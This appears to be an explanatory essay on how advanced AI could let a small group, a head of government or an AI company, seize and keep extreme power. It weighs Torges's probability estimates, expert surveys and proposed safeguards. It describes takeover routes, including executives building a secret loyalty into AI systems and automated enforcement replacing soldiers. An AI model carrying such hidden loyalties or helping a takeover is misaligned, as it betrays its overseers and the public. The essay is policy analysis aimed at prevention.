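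An autocrat starts further along because his courts and army already obey him, but he still needs the AI. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an article in Forethought's newsletter, Torges (2026) notes that autocracies currently trail in most respects. They might catch up by stealing models, sabotaging competitors, putting AI into their armies sooner, or investing enormous sums of state money. Torges gives this route a 2–10% chance of ending with a small group in control of the future. He thinks autocracies would do better if advanced AI took longer to arrive, since industrial capacity would then matter more.

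### When the two work together

A company seeking power is held back mainly by its government, while a president's main obstacle is getting machines that obey him. An alliance would remove much of both obstacles, because the company could build the systems and vouch for them while the president kept regulators and police away. Torges considers an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company one of the two most likely routes. The other is an autocracy overtaking the democracies.

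The partners would have good reason to distrust each other. Once the machines obeyed the president, he would no longer need the executives. They could foresee this and build in a secret loyalty to themselves as insurance, and he could foresee that too. Such suspicion might prevent the alliance, or lead to a struggle that exposed it.

Small changes in the estimate for each link can greatly change the estimate for the whole chain. If five links each have an 80% chance of holding, as with the stages a secret loyalty has to survive, all five hold about a third of the time. At 60% each, they all hold only 8% of the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step does not automatically support the entire pathway. Good evidence that AI helps police suppress protest, for example, does little to show whether a president could replace his army. But the links are not independent,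 because a leader who gets past one link gains resources for the next. Multiplying separate guesses can therefore make a chain look less likely than it is.

### Why it might last

Seizing one country would not by itself amount to extreme power concentration, since no government today makes all the important decisions. The new rulers would also have to stay in power. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons AI might make staying in power easier than ever.

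Strikes would lose their force if machines did the work. Even oil states have been vulnerable to strikes. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers stopped most of the country's exports, and the Shah left the country within months. A ruler with automated oil fields would not have faced such a strike. This is the least speculative part of the argument, but it holds only if automation reaches the few jobs on which everything else depends.

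With automated enforcement, a leader would no longer risk police or soldiers changing sides. This is more speculative, because no army is close to operating without people.

AI could also preserve a ruler's values after his death. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) found that of 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, 92% left a regime that survived them. But a dictator's death can still change what the regime does. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors began releasing more than a million prisoners. AI officials with Stalin's values might have kept them locked up. This is the most speculative of the four reasons, because the AI would have to apply those values faithfully to situations its maker never imagined, through decades of retraining and replacement, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

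The last reason is that a ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979 and lost power because Vietnam invaded. A world government would face no such invasion. But no state has come close to ruling the world, and any state that tried would have to subdue several others that have nuclear weapons.

A regime can last a lifetime much more easily than it can last forever. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 36% chance of surviving for 50 years. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, that chance would rise to 95%, but the regime would still have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Permanent rule would require the risk to fall almost to zero and stay there.

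### What the estimates measure

Torges estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, meaning that they can choose civilisation's long-run direction and nobody can remove them. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. He attributes most of the risk to routes involving a head of government. He puts the routes through company leaders lower, at about 8%, mainly because a company's own government could see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

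Torges gave each route a probability range, using both his gut feeling and a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut feelings, then added up the midpoints. Adding is reasonable because only one group can end up in control, but using midpoints is more questionable. The midpoint of a 2–10% range is 6%, which is too high if the true figure is probably near the bottom. Torges accepts that the total could be a few points lower, or about 25% if he included routes he left out.

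The probability of nearly every route depends on Torges's estimate of about a 70% chance that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. If the right figure were 35%, those routes would be half as likely and the total would fall from 23% to roughly 12%. The 23% also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that the AI is reliable. Someone who gave superintelligence a 60% chance, and reliable AI a 50% chance if it arrived, would multiply 23% by 0.6 and 0.5 and get about 7%.

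The estimate also leaves out cases where power becomes concentrated without anyone deliberately seizing it, such as the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and his ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because readers can examine his reasons for the ranking.

Expert surveys cover a much broader topic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. A total of 272 experts took part in three rounds in late 2025, covering 24 risks. They rated severity only for risks they had expertise in, by dividing probability among five levels of harm.

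"Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" came fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the top three at 3.49. Experts gave it an 18% chance (margin of error 12% to 25%) of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. With cost-effective measures, their estimate fell to 11%. Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts which three risks they were most worried would cause harm over the next five years. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8%.

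The 18% is much less dramatic than it sounds because the survey defines both the risk and a catastrophe broadly. The risk category covers "concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups" that leads to unfairly shared benefits and greater inequality. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, the global collapse of democracy, or a financial loss above $100 billion, which is about a seventh of what the hyperscalers expected to invest in AI in 2026. So an expert could expect a catastrophe without expecting anyone to take over a country, let alone the world. The survey is good evidence that specialists take power concentration as seriously as cyberattacks, but it cannot confirm or refute Torges's 23%.

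The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described three endgames for superintelligence. In one, a single company becomes powerful enough to shut out every competitor and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run their AI. Altman may know more than most about what such a company could do, but his description of this outcome as possible does not show that it is likely.

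### Power might stay dispersed anyway

The extreme outcomes may never come close to happening. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) calls one possible result of human-level AI "not much". In that case, progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and governments cope. 80,000 Hours adds that there may be a low limit to how good AI can get at persuasion or research. Voters, journalists and people who are already powerful would resist losing their influence if they could tell what was happening.

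Recent history supports part of this, since rivals have so far kept up with the leading AI companies. If that continues, the company-led chain probably fails at its first step.

Competition between companies protects much less against a head of government, who needs only one willing supplier, and it does nothing to preserve workers' bargaining power. Those dangers require political safeguards, which take time to build and might not be ready if AI progresses very fast.

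### Could concentration make the world safer?

Some people would accept more concentration of power to avoid other dangers. A developer with no competitors would face less pressure to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war with each other. And if only one group had AI that could design biological weapons, fewer people could misuse it.

A milder version of this argument is that careful AI companies should race ahead and use their lead to make powerful AI safe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attributes such a plan to the writer Scott Alexander. The companies would release their AI only just before less careful competitors caught up. Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (vitalik.eth, 2026) that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering race for supremacy, since in both cases people who think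 they are the good guys build dangerous AI first.

His objection raises a difficulty, because every competitor can make the same argument about itself. If the winner stands to control everything, each competitor will take greater risks to avoid coming second. The benefits of concentration would come only after a race that had made accidents and war more likely.

Whether the benefits arrived would depend on who won. 80,000 Hours suggests that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to repress people and could make everyone rich. But people willing to seize power may well be cruel or selfish, and a ruler who started out kind would face no consequences for changing his mind. 80,000 Hours leaves open whether concentrating power would reduce other AI risks overall.

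The case for limiting access to a few dangerous capabilities is much stronger than the case for letting one group control everything. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has helped limit the number of nuclear-armed states to nine without putting one of them in charge of the rest. Inspections and shared safety rules could also reduce competitive pressure while allowing several developers to remain.

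### Restraining companies without freeing governments

Measures against one powerful actor can strengthen another. Suppose that 8 of Torges's 23 points of risk come from company leaders and the other 15 all involve heads of government. A law that halved the risk from company leaders but raised the risk involving heads of government by a third would cut 4 points and add 5, raising the total to 24.

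| Measure | Effect on company leaders | Effect on a head of government |
|---|---|---|
| Government takes over AI companies | Removes their control | Gives him the models |
| Companies may restrict military uses | Lets executives influence defence policy | Makes abuse harder |
| Several companies share defence contracts | Makes each easier to replace | Little, if one will do what he wants |
| Legislature, courts and auditors get the best AI too | Makes their conduct easier to check | Makes his conduct easier to check |
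| AI obeys the law over anyone's orders | Stops it from serving them illegally | Restrains him unless he can rewrite the law |

The last two measures restrain both executives and the president, rather than just moving control from executives to the president. 80,000 Hours also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, which would leave other governments with some AI of their own if an American company or president tried to cut them off.

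Even good measures can backfire if they persuade people that a struggle for control has begun. A leader who believes rivals are about to seize power may try to seize it first, and detailed accounts of how a small group could succeed may give ideas to people who had not considered trying. 80,000 Hours therefore favours work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules, over publishing ever more detailed plans for a takeover.
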